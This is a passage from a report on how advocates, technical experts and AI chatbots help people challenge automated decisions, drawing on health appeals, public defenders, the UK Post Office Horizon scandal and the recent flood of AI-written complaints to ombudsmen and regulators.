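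Congress authorised the grants permanently but soon stopped funding them. Families USA's *Fund Consumer Assistance Programs in Every State* (2021) says Congress last appropriated money in 2010, while Community Catalyst's *Consumer Assistance Programs Overview* dates the last funding to 2012. In Texas, nine employees expected to lose their jobs, and the state planned to send their hotline's calls to a general insurance number whose staff knew less about health cover (Bangor Daily News, *Congress inaction threatens consumer health insurance programs in Texas, Maine, other states*, 2012). About 30 states have since found other money. Connecticut charges insurers for its office, so the companies that issue denials pay for the help and the office is protected from federal budget cuts.

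England has kept its service but let it shrink. Central government has provided £15.11 million a year since 2019–20, and by 2023–24 inflation had left the grant worth about 20% less than in 2015–16. Councils do not have to spend it on advocacy. The 41 councils that could give Healthwatch England an exact figure spent an average of £54,568 each, enough for about two advocates. An equal share of the grant would be about £99,000 per council, though these 41 may be smaller than most. Some services have stopped advertising and now reserve full support for the most vulnerable people. Nobody can tell how many people miss out, because councils don't have to report nationally how many they help.

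### Help with land in India and housing in Boston

Patquients' schemes show who can provide an advocate and how to pay for one, but show less about advocates' daily work. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) interviewed 44 people: applicants for land near Chennai in India or for housing help around Boston, their helpers, and the officials who decided their applications.

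The Indian applicants belonged to the Irula, a historically marginalised tribal community, and needed free land deeds before they could build a house. Officials sometimes demanded bribes or claimed that an application had never arrived. Coordinators from a local charity, who were Irula themselves, went door to door to find out which documents each family lacked. They kept dated copies of every application and asked the official to sign the copy at each follow-up visit. If that failed, they could file a freedom of information request, take the application to a more senior official, or ask the charity's lawyer to go to court.

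In Boston, applicants generally had ten days to answer letters from the housing authority, and case managers made sure they were ready. One case manager noticed that officials were asking for information the rules did not require, which could have led to a refusal for an undocumented immigrant. Lawyers turned people's stories into legal arguments. A tenant might apologise and promise that it would not happen again, while a lawyer would explain that the tenant had a medical condition, describe the treatment, and show why the problem was unlikely to recur.

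One woman won her appeal with a case manager's help but still did not know why the authority had refused her. "I still don't understand," she told the researchers. Her case manager understood the reasons well enough to help her win. Much of the research on automated decisions is about writing explanations that everyone can follow, but it may sometimes be enough for a helper to follow them. Even after winning, the woman said she would not appeal again because she didn't want to bother anybody.

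Karusala and colleagues call this kind of help "accompaniment", a term from the physician Paul Farmer, who used it for care that dealt with a patient's poverty as well as their illness. The helper learns from the person, takes their side, and stays until the person considers the task finished. Accompaniment can matter even when the case is hopeless. A woman who lost her housing voucher accepted that she had no legal defence, but said an advocate would at least have let her leave the hearing with her dignity.

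Algorithms did not make the decisions in either setting the study examined. Many participants were recruited through charities, lawyers and case managers, so people who had received help were probably overrepresented. In India, a charity worker translated some of the interviews, which may have discouraged criticism of the charity. The study shows how helpers work, but it can't be used to estimate how often they succeed.

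But one of the Boston lawyers was preparing a case about software that landlords used to screen tenants. Housing charities found people the software had rejected and helped them deal with the rejection. This everyday casework let the lawyers test which applications passed and how the landlords and the software company responded to appeals. Without it, the lawyers would have had few rejections to study.

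### What carries over to automated decisions

Outreach is the easiest part of patient advocacy to adapt for people harmed by automated decisions. A charity cannot always go door to door to find people refused benefits or loans, but the decision-maker has all their addresses and can tell them where to get help. In 2023 Connecticut made insurers put a box about appeals and the advocate's office on the front page of denial letters. ProPublica reported that more than 40% of the office's referrals over the next two years came from people who had received the new letters. It gave no earlier figure, so the size of the effect is unclear. Maryland has required a similar notice in bold at the top of denial letters since October 2025.

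Adding such a notice takes very little work if software writes the letters. TennCare could have told everyone it refused about the Tennessee Justice Center by changing one template. Somebody has to keep the details up to date, though. In another case in the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's guide, a woman who complained about her mother's death learned about advocates only at the end of the hospital's reply, which named the wrong organisation.

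Staying with a person throughout also makes sense for automated decisions, because many go wrong before the refusal. In its questionnaire, TennCare did not ask Carlissa Caudill about the federal benefit that qualified her. An advocate helping her fill it in could have added this and perhaps prevented the refusal. But this help takes many hours, and a service with two advocates can offer it to only a few people. The others may have to manage with a phone call and a template letter, as many patients in England already do.

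Personal contacts are likely to help less with automated decisions. A worker at the Indian charity said it knew "down to what table the application is on", but an application refused by software may never have reached a member of staff. A lender may buy its score from another company, and someone locked out of an online account may not find a person to phone. An advocate can still build relationships with the staff who can override the software, but first has to find out who they are.

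The biggest difference is that patients usually have a doctor who has examined them, knows the insurer's vocabulary and often files the appeal. KFF Health News' *Fighting a Health Insurance Denial?* recommends asking the doctor's office for help before calling the insurer, and says the doctor can discuss the case by phone with a medical professional who works for the insurer. Doctors also have a financial reason to help, since a successful appeal may get them paid. Rejected job applicants rarely have an expert who already knows their case and gains if they win.

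Even a good doctor is an expert on the patient but not on the software used to decide the patient's care. Ethel Jacobs's doctor could have described her dementia in full detail without discovering that Arkansas had used the wrong calculation to cut her care.

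## Giving advocates access to technical experts

Ethel Jacobs's lawyer exposed the wrong calculation by questioning the algorithm's designer in court. Few advocates will get that chance, and many will not need it, because dealing with a missing payslip or a wrong address takes no technical skill. But advocates need to know which cases require an expert and where to find one.

### What an advocate needs to know

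An AI-literate advocate can recognise an automated decision, ask for the right records and tell when to call a technical expert. The advocate does not need to read code, but should know whether the system applies fixed rules or a statistical model, because that determines which records to ask for. The advocate should also be able to compare the file with the client's documents and work through a simple rule by hand.

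Recognising the software can be the hardest part. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in or with US public defender offices, which represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. One of them, an expert in technology law, recalled defenders who mistook a report from a new kind of DNA software for an ordinary DNA test. The defenders did not know which words to look for, though nobody had hidden anything. A one-page list of telltale phrases might have been enough for them to recognise the software.

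An advocate should consider calling a specialist when the result has changed but the client's facts have not, when the decision-maker cannot reproduce its own figure, or when the argument depends on how often the system is wrong. The specialist can read the code or technical documents, calculate error rates, choose counterfactual queries and explain the results to a tribunal. Asking a narrow question saves money. Finding out whether the program used a client's diabetes diagnosis might take an afternoon if the records exist, while deciding whether the algorithm is fair could take months.

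### An interface for social counsellors

*Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes how welfare fraud software has wrongly accused thousands of people around the world. Many of those people will turn to a social counsellor before they find a lawyer. For *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with counsellors to design an interface for understanding and contesting the output of a welfare fraud detection system. Over three stages, the researchers studied what the counsellors needed to know, turned this into requirements, and built and evaluated rough versions, then detailed ones.

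The counsellors gave priority to information about procedure and to tools for exploring the model's predictions. They wanted short, clear explanations that took account of how the information might affect a client emotionally. Conversational explanations worked well because counsellors could ask about whatever mattered in the case. The explanations could also suggest grounds for a challenge and help counsellors talk to clients.

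The interface could not contest decisions itself, though. That still involved the counsellor, the client and the agency, and human intervention remained crucial. The study was about designing a useful tool, so we can't tell from it whether counsellors who have one win more cases.

The Dutch landlords in Yurrita's interviews had little use for a list of numbers from a model, but these counsellors wanted to explore one. The two groups dealt with different systems, but their responses suggest that an explanation that is useless to the affected person can still be valuable to someone helping them.

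Leaving people alone with an explanation may also be risky. *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI* (Schmude, 2025) summarizes a study in which 24 people without technical knowledge could ask an examiner about one of two systems, a program that predicted job-seekers' chances of finding work or a health wristband. The answers made them more confident, but they still had trouble finding the information they needed and judging how well they understood it. Some tried to leave the understanding to someone else, which is reasonable when a good helper is available.

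### What stops public defenders from testing software

Jin and Salehi interviewed thirteen public defenders in 2022 and 2023, along with technologists, a scientist and the technology law expert. The interviewees discussed software that the government uses against defendants, such as facial recognition, gunshot detectors and programs that interpret mixtures of several people's DNA. A judge or jury makes the final decision in these cases, but a defender who wants to challenge the software faces many of the same obstacles as someone contesting a benefit refusal.

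The most basic obstacle is time. Jin and Salehi cite a 2019 report that some defenders in New Orleans handled more than 19,000 minor cases a year, which left seven minutes for each client. Requests for records can also take so long that a client waits in jail for them, or they arrive just before the trial.

Money is another obstacle to finding an expert. In one defender's area, the courts paid experts only at the end of a case, and few experts wanted to work on those terms. Many people who understand the software work for the company that makes it or for the government. The few independent experts get requests from all over the country.

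Even a willing expert may have little to examine. Companies called their code a trade secret, and one made experts sign an agreement that, read strictly, would have stopped them from telling the court about a fault without the company's consent. Other records had never existed. One defender said that police using facial recognition had to keep only a screenshot of the first eight of about 200 results.

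DNA software shows why defenders want to run a program themselves. It compares how well two stories explain the DNA found at the scene, for example:

Likelihood ratio = P(DNA result if the defendant and two strangers left it) ÷ P(DNA result if three strangers left it)

A ratio of a million means the result is a million times more probable on the first story than on the second, not that the defendant is a million times more likely to be guilty. Suppose the defence thinks the defendant's brother left the DNA. Brothers share much of their DNA, so replacing one of the three strangers with the brother could make the ratio far smaller. But laboratories often tested only the prosecutor's version. Defenders could ask for another run, though one defender said laboratories often told the prosecutor about such requests, which could reveal the defence's strategy.

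Many of the defenders also thought that judges trusted machines and police too readily. Some judges had accepted the new DNA programs because they trusted traditional DNA tests, although the programs often analyse much more difficult samples. One defender said that judges who depended on reappointment might not want to reject a tool the police considered necessary. Jin and Salehi did not interview any judges or prosecutors, so these are only the defenders' views. But Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that civil litigators have also warned of judges accepting AI evidence at face value.

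A draft rule from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which helps write the rules for US federal courts, would hold machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert testimony when a party offers it without an expert witness. That party would have to show that the software was reliable. The defence lawyers' association NACDL (2026) supported addressing the problem but asked the committee to pause and consider the draft's effects.

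When defenders came close to testing the software, prosecutors or companies sometimes withdrew the evidence, or prosecutors offered a better plea deal. Defenders usually had to accept because their duty was to the client. When the next client faced the same software, defenders knew no more about its reliability. The Australian government did much the same when it cancelled Madeleine Masterton's Robodebt.

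### Four ways to supply an expert

| Source of expertise | Example | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists inside an office | Legal Aid Society, New York City | The office | Small offices cannot afford them |
| Shared national unit | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, US | Mostly grants and donations | It cannot work on every case |
| University or volunteers | A pay study of Shipt delivery workers, US | Universities, grants and volunteers | Help may end with a course or a grant |
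| Expert chosen by the affected side | Workers' representatives in the EU | The employer or platform | So far limited mainly to work |

The Legal Aid Society employs its own digital forensics staff and has lawyers who specialise in DNA evidence. One of the defenders Jin and Salehi interviewed said having experts in the office made a "night and day" difference, because lawyers could get almost instant feedback on an idea.

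The office also needs someone who can help lawyers and analysts understand each other. A defender said the analysts did not know what mattered in court, and the lawyers could not see how to use what the analysts had found. Several offices had a lawyer who acted as a go-between. Having one is probably the cheapest improvement for an office that cannot hire a technologist, but the role still takes time, and one interviewee was doing it on top of their official job.

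A shared unit makes sense when many agencies buy the same software from one supplier. The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub supports advocates across the US dealing with faulty benefits technology. It produced *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), on human oversight of benefits systems, with the Center for Democracy & Technology. Such a unit can keep what one lawyer learned before a settlement and pass it on to the next. But local law still matters. A defender who had collected strategies from colleagues around the country said it was impossible to know how they would work in the defender's own state until someone tried them there.

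University researchers can sometimes test a system without the company's cooperation. In 2020 the delivery company Shipt changed how it calculated workers' pay without publishing the new formula. A doctoral student at MIT built a tool that let workers text in screenshots of their pay. The combined records of about 200 workers showed that roughly four in ten were earning less than before, a pattern no single worker could have shown. The method works when people receive regular results that they can share, but it would be much harder to use for a one-off loan refusal.

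### Experts whom the employer pays

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires companies that organise work through an app, such as delivery and taxi platforms, to inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated monitoring or decision-making systems. The representatives can choose an expert to help them examine the plans and form an opinion. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's costs, as long as they are proportionate. National governments can limit how often representatives ask for an expert.

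EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a government has missed the deadline, representatives will generally struggle to enforce the right against a private platform. The right is also collective and meant for consultation about the system. A courier whose account the platform has closed can ask for an explanation and a review, but cannot use this provision to hire a personal expert.

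German law has a broader version for employees, who can elect a works council with a legal right to information and a say in many decisions. The council can normally bring in an expert at the employer's expense only if it needs one for its work, and employers often dispute the need. Since 2021 the law has presumed that an expert is necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The council and the employer still have to agree on who the expert will be, what they will examine and what they will charge, and a labour court can decide if they cannot agree. The employer can therefore still dispute these terms, or whether the software counts as AI, but not whether the council needs an expert to assess AI.

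Both laws give representatives a say in choosing the expert, even though the other side pays. The British Post Office case shows the risk of letting the organisation under examination control the records and the contract as well as pay the expert.

### The Post Office and Second Sight

In 1999 the state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system now run by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters ran most branches as their own businesses. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters repay it and prosecuted hundreds of them for offences such as theft and false accounting.

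In 2003 a technical expert, Jason Coyne, examined Horizon for a court in a dispute between the Post Office and Julie Wolstenholme, a sub-postmistress in Lancashire. He concluded that many of her calls to the helpline had been about faults in the system. The Post Office settled the case and kept prosecuting sub-postmasters. Charles McLachlan, the expert for another defendant, Seema Misra, could not get all the data he asked for. A Fujitsu engineer defended the system at her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

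In 2012, under pressure from campaigners and a group of MPs led by James Arbuthnot, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants. The firm was asked to find out whether Horizon had systemic problems, including in the training and support for its users. The MPs and campaigners accepted the choice of firm, and the Post Office paid for the work.

In its interim report of July 2013, Second Sight said it had so far found no system-wide problems with the software, but it disclosed two defects that had affected 76 branches and criticised the support given to sub-postmasters. The findings led a barrister to warn the Post Office privately that the Fujitsu engineer had known about bugs and had not told the courts. The Post Office stopped most of its prosecutions, but for years it did not disclose the barrister's advice to the people it had already convicted.

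The Post Office then set up a mediation scheme, which about 150 people applied to join, and Second Sight began to review their cases. Second Sight asked for the complete prosecution files, which would have shown what the Post Office's lawyers knew when they brought charges, but the Post Office refused to hand them over. Second Sight also failed to get all the emails it wanted about a Fujitsu office where a sub-postmaster said he had seen staff change branch accounts remotely. It could not get full details of the accounts in which the Post Office held unexplained surpluses, which might have included sub-postmasters' money.

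In February 2015 Ian Henderson of Second Sight told a parliamentary committee about the missing files. The next month the Post Office closed the scheme's independently chaired working group and gave Second Sight notice, just before the firm was due to deliver its second report. Second Sight completed the report anyway and found that the Post Office had often failed to identify the cause of a shortfall before prosecuting, and that Horizon could be systemically flawed from a user's point of view. The Post Office rejected the criticism.

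The campaigner Alan Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office with money from a commercial litigation funder. Coyne was now their expert, and the court's disclosure rules gave him access to Fujitsu's records of known errors. In December 2019 the judge ruled that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Post Office had already agreed to pay £57.75 million, most of which went on the costs of the case. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds of convictions. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said the Post Office had spent more than £100 million on its defence (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

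Coyne had the skill to find faults in 2003, but his work exposed the whole system only when he had the backing of a court with power over the records and claimants who refused to drop the question. Second Sight had neither protection. A similar review would be safer if the contract listed the records in advance, an independent party held the fee, and the expert could publish the findings even if the client ended the work early.

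### The presumption that computers work

Until 1999, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the requirement, partly because it had become awkward to apply to ordinary records. Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence a sub-postmaster needed to challenge that presumption.

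In January 2025 the ministry asked for views on changing the rule. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished the presumption. Courts could still have accepted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but they would have had to satisfy themselves that any other computer evidence was reliable.

Arbuthnot, now a member of the House of Lords, told the debate that the minister seemed determined to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure instead. He also said that France, Germany and India were stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still functioned. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and the bill became law that spring (UK Parliament, 2026). The presumption therefore stayed in place, and any protection will depend on the court rules and guidance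 for prosecutors.

Abolishing the presumption would let defendants demand proof that a system is reliable, but they would still need someone who could assess that proof. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people could make their case without proper access to the system that had produced the evidence. Probable Futures, a research project based at Northumbria University, told the ministry that reform would work only if the people affected had adequate resources.

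### Whether people have a right to an expert

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations from powerful institutions to stand up for themselves, an ability Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy". They need to know the rules so they can plan their lives, and how an institution applied those rules so they can object when it treats them wrongly. An explanation they cannot understand doesn't help them do either, so Vredenburgh suggests that the right to an explanation may have to include help from someone like a caseworker, who can interpret the explanation and advise on what to do with it.

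Huang and Grote cite an earlier paper that Grote co-wrote, which argues that we cannot assume ordinary people have the statistical and subject knowledge to interpret explanations of algorithms correctly. This is a reason to provide the caseworker, though it is usually raised as an objection to a right to explanation.

The strongest objection is probably the cost. An agency that automated its decisions to save money might have to spend the savings on caseworkers. Some critics also see a double standard, since institutions rarely provide an expert to explain a human's decision. Schmude points out that making decisions easier to contest can overload the agency that has to reconsider them.

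The cost of expert help per person depends largely on how many people the same error affects. Suppose a specialist needs 100 hours to find an error in a benefits formula. If the error affected 5,000 people, that would be 72 seconds of work per person, rather than 100 hours for a single case. Most people with a wrong fact on file do not need a specialist, so an agency could offer everyone an advocate and let the advocates call on a few specialists.

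This answer works less well for someone like Yaojun, the vegan with an unusual blood disorder in Huang and Grote's example. His problem is technical, but solving it may help almost nobody else. A charity or a national unit with limited money would sensibly choose a case that affected thousands of people instead. If Vredenburgh is right that each person is owed the means to object, Yaojun has as strong a claim to an expert as any of those people, even though his case would cost far more per person.

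## Using AI chatbots to prepare complaints

Yaojun could also ask an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT about his rating, at little or no cost. If he typed in the hospital's explanation and his diagnosis, a good chatbot would probably point out why the usual worry about a vegan diet may not apply to him. It could then draft a letter asking the hospital to look again. It could not tell him whether the hospital's model had any input for his blood disorder, because only the hospital and its supplier know that.

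### What a chatbot can do without the records

| Task | What a chatbot can do with the person's own papers | What only the decision-maker can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the letter | Put it in plain language and list the reasons it gives | The real reason, if the letter contains only stock text |
| Find the rule | Look up the published law or policy and compare it with the person's facts | Unpublished rules and cut-offs |
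| Check a calculation | Repeat a fixed-rule calculation from payslips | The figures the software used |
| Draft | Write a request for records, a complaint or an appeal | The entry or output that was wrong |
| Track deadlines | Work out the dates and, in some products, send reminders | Confirmation that the appeal arrived on time |
| Spot an unfair model | Suggest questions to ask | Results for other people |

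A chatbot could have helped Carlissa Caudill a great deal. The rule that qualified her was public, so a chatbot that knew she received SSI could have drafted much the same letter as the Tennessee Justice Center did. It would have helped DiJuana Davis less, because nothing in her papers showed the merged records. The chatbot might still have offered a plausible explanation, so people should ask it to separate what is in the letter they received from what it is guessing.

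### Services that write insurance appeals

Counterforce Health, a non-profit in North Carolina, drafts appeals for patients to send. Patients upload their denial letter, insurance policy and supporting documents, such as a doctor's letter. The service is free, and its technology also runs Triage Cancer's *Triage Health Appeals Navigator*. Claimable, which launched in 2024, charges about $50 an appeal. It restricts its software to medical studies, insurance law, clinical policies and earlier appeals to avoid invented facts, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. As a result, it covers only 28 conditions and 90 treatments.

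All the published success rates come from the companies themselves, and they vary. Claimable's co-founder, Warris Bokhari, cited 80% to TIME (2026) but 75% in WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*. Counterforce's rate was over 50% in GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025) and 70% in CareYaya's *ABC News WTVD Spotlights Counterforce Health*.

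The companies' success rates are also compared with different averages. Claimable described its 80% as 1.6 times the average, which implies an average of 50%, while GrepBeat compared Counterforce with an average of 40%. Neither average comes from similar patients who appealed without the software. Claimable chooses which conditions to cover, and people who pay $50 or gather their own documents may have stronger cases than most. In Medicare Advantage, insurers already reversed about 80% of the refusals that patients appealed.

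These services could do more good by increasing the number of appeals than by improving each one. Patients with marketplace plans appeal about 3 in every 1,000 denials. If half of those appeals succeed, one more appeal per 1,000 denials would add as many wins as raising the success rate from 50% to 67%.

### Trials in advice work

An advice worker who uses a chatbot can check its answer before a client acts on it, at least in theory. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 125 caseworkers from non-profit groups in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food aid programme. The researchers randomly chose 31 to work alone and showed the other 94 a chatbot's suggested answer to each question. They set the suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% were correct. The results therefore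 show how people respond to good and bad advice, regardless of which model gives it.

Caseworkers working alone answered 49% of questions correctly. Those with a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time scored 27 percentage points higher. But on questions where the researchers compared good and bad suggestions, a wrong one lowered accuracy by 18 points. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, by about two-thirds. Caseworkers also ignored good advice, and got only 65% of the hard questions correct even when the chatbot was always right. Their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy was almost unrelated to its real accuracy, so having a human check the answers offers less protection than it seems to.

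The chatbot saved no time, since the typical question took 37 seconds with it and 38 without, not counting the time needed to type a question. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, describe the same trial and a 14-week pilot of a real chatbot with 61 caseworkers. About 65% of those with access used it, but use declined over time, and the pilot could not show whether it made their work easier. Chen and colleagues say the tool helped newer staff most, but in the trial, years of experience made little difference to the results.

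Affected people have also used a chatbot directly. Propel runs an app that over 5 million people use each month to check their SNAP balance. Some miss a payment because they forgot to sign a form or send a payslip. They may then reapply, which can add up to a month's delay, when sending the missing paperwork would have been enough. *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits*, Guarino's report for the company, describes an AI chat that helped about 1,000 of these people find the cause and the quickest fix in spring 2025. Staff took over when the chat could not help. People who had this help or a simpler online guide got their benefits back sooner than a randomly chosen control group. Guarino calls the improvement "modest but meaningful" but gives no figures. When one person switched to Haitian Creole halfway through, the chat switched too, which made it particularly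 useful to them.

British charities have kept staff between the software and the client. According to Stanford Law School, Citizens Advice requires a supervisor to check every answer from Caddy, its AI assistant for advisers, and clients always speak to a human. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports on more than 500 AI-drafted letters confirming what debt advisers had told clients. Over 45% were ready to send, and another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. A drafting tool is probably safest when, as here, an adviser has already worked out the advice.

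AI can also help people who never respond to a lawsuit. When someone does not answer a suit over a debt, the court may rule against them by default, and a reviewer has to check that the creditor's papers are in order. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for these reviewers and found that their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and each check took over a quarter less time. Unlike the caseworkers, these reviewers had the file in front of them.

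### More complaints, and longer ones

Bodies that receive complaints have begun to report flooding, which is when AI tools increase the number or complexity of submissions and strain the body that receives them. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) searched for flooding in 12 countries for their paper *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They used an AI model with web search to find 2,288 services that might be affected. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made submissions easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had blamed AI. A human reviewer checked every case before including it.

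This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Government officials named AI as a cause in 58 of them, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Submissions became longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, and both happened in half. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Some letters were more than 4,000 pages long.

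The study cannot show how much of any increase AI caused. Only 25 cases had yearly figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Officials may also blame AI for a backlog that has other causes. But they are unlikely to notice that a chatbot helped write a complaint if it is short and clear, so the study may have missed many cases. Schmitz and colleagues consider the strain moderate so far.

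New Zealand's Chief Ombudsman, John Allen, said in October 2026 that AI was "putting pressure on the entire official information system". The Office of the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026) reports a significant increase in people using AI to request information, and more complaints that appear to be AI-generated. It does not give the numbers. Allen's office accepts that AI can help people who struggle to express a complaint, but says it can also bury the main point under small details and errors.

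Complaints to The Property Ombudsman in the UK were more than 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) also mentions new rights for renters and greater awareness of those rights, so AI explains only part of the rise. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports that Rhondda Cynon Taf Council in Wales has noticed more social services complaints that were probably written by AI. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* (November 2026) describes public bodies dealing with more and longer complaints with no extra budget.

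The largest count comes from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which forwards people's complaints to banks, lenders and credit bureaus. These are the totals in the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026):

| Year | Complaints |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. In 2025, 88% concerned credit reports. The CFPB lists AI tools as one cause of the rise in credit report complaints, along with credit repair firms, social media influencers, and businesses that dispute accurate entries to improve customers' scores. It does not estimate how much each contributed.

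### A burden, or complaints that people used to give up on?

Many officials see the increase as a burden. Karen Stevens, who runs New Zealand's insurance and financial services ombudsman scheme, has received complaints 300 pages long, according to *AI-written complaints too long and often wrong, ombudsman says*. Staff have to read them and check laws that may not exist, while other people wait. The scheme has also warned that wrong advice gives people unrealistic hopes (Lucas, 2026, *IFSO warns consumers to verify AI-generated complaint advice*).

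But if the effort of writing used to stop people with good cases, we should expect more complaints when writing becomes easy. In that case, the complaints were always justified, and the old workload was low only because people gave up.

Evidence from the US federal courts gives some support to both views. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied about 2.8 million civil cases. The share in which the person suing had no lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% after, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of the data. Cohen-Sasson then scored complaints in two large categories for signs of AI writing, such as even sentence lengths and words that chatbots often use. Among complaints written freely instead of on a court form, the share with a high score rose by 13.9 percentage points.

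Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints with high scores, compared with 53.6% of the others, even though the high-scoring complaints cited more law. Their win rate was also slightly lower, but with only about three wins in 47 judgments, the difference could be chance. Many recent cases were still open, and a high score does not prove that anyone used AI.

The dismissal rate can rise without AI making anyone's case worse, because people who would not have brought a case before may have weaker cases than those who would have brought one anyway. Suppose 100 of 1,000 complainants win without chatbots, and 130 of 1,500 win with them. The success rate falls from 10% to 8.7%, but 30 more people get a remedy, and the body handling the complaints has to read 500 more of them. Whether that is worth it depends on how much each remedy is worth and how long each complaint takes to read.

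Chatbots may be helping people who can afford court fees more than the poorer people who most need help. The share of people without lawyers whose fees were waived because of low income fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Still, frequent litigants did not file most of the high-scoring complaints. About 79% of these came from people who had not appeared in the data before, compared with 70% of other complaints.

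The CFPB's figures are just as ambiguous. In 2025, the three big credit bureaus reported correcting something or giving other non-financial help in 2.1 million complaints, up from 1.3 million in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with a system "overwhelmed by fictitious claims", a phrase from a CFPB report quoted in WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). But the CFPB says that companies have used that response category differently, and a bureau might remove a disputed entry even if it was accurate. One credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of the about 469,800 complaints that companies returned as suspected fraud, so the total may reflect that bureau's practices as much as the complaints.

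An ombudsman could settle much of this by taking a random sample of complaints with and without signs of AI use, giving investigators a short summary of the facts in each, and comparing how many they uphold in each group. The office could also record the reading time. None of the bodies mentioned here has published such a comparison.

### Fees, limits and other responses

Schmitz and colleagues found that in 56% of the cases they studied, governments had responded explicitly to being flooded with submissions, usually with small measures. The quickest responses make it harder to submit, which also tends to shut out the people who most need help.

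| Response | Speed | Whom it may shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | Fast if a payment system exists, though the law may forbid it | People with little money |
| Limit on submissions per person or phone number | Fast | Advocates who file for many clients, and families who share a phone |
| Identity check | Fairly fast for a phone code, slow for a national digital identity | People without a phone or the right documents |
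| Page limit or short form | Fast for a simple change, years for a full redesign | People whose problem does not fit the form |
| More staff | Slow, because it needs a budget and training | Nobody |
| AI triage | Fairly fast for one step, slow for the whole process | People whose unusual complaint the software misreads |

These measures also solve different problems, since a limit of one complaint a month reduces the number of complaints and a page limit reduces their length. Australia's government considered charging for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-written ones. A fee would reduce the number of requests, but an affected person may need to make one to find out what the software did. Refunding the fee to people who win would not help those who cannot afford to pay it.

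The CFPB has mostly chosen to make complaining harder. Since February 2026 it has warned people not to complain about a credit report until they have disputed the error with the credit bureau. The warnings also appear for other kinds of complaint and require people to agree to "legally dubious" statements, according to *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) by NCLC, a consumer law group. People who create an online account must now verify both an email address and a mobile number. American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports that the credit bureaus' trade group had asked for this kind of check and for a limit on complaints per phone number. WTOP reported a proposal to cut the complaints team by 40% from its size at the start of 2025. With twice as many complaints as the year before, a cut that large would leave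 the CFPB little choice but to discourage people from complaining or automate more of the work.

A short form with good questions seems a better first step. Allen's office wants to know who and what a complaint is about and what the person wants, which a form could collect in three boxes. South Australia's energy and water ombudsman already uses AI in its online form to ask follow-up questions when an answer is unclear, according to EWOSA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*. People can then correct their complaint before they send it. A phone line and a box for anything else would help people whose complaints do not fit the form.

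Decision-makers could also reduce the volume of complaints by writing better refusal letters. A person who knows which rule they failed and what data the software used can answer in a few lines. If the letter contains only stock text, they have to guess what went wrong, and a chatbot makes it easy to send every guess at once.

### How to write a short complaint with AI

Ombudsmen investigate for themselves, so they need facts more than legal argument. The following rules draw on advice from several complaint bodies.

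1. **Start with your own account.** Write down what happened, with dates, before opening the chatbot. Office of the Ombudsman's *Policy on the Use of AI tools to prepare material for correspondence*, from Ireland, says that complaints padded by AI generally take longer to deal with.
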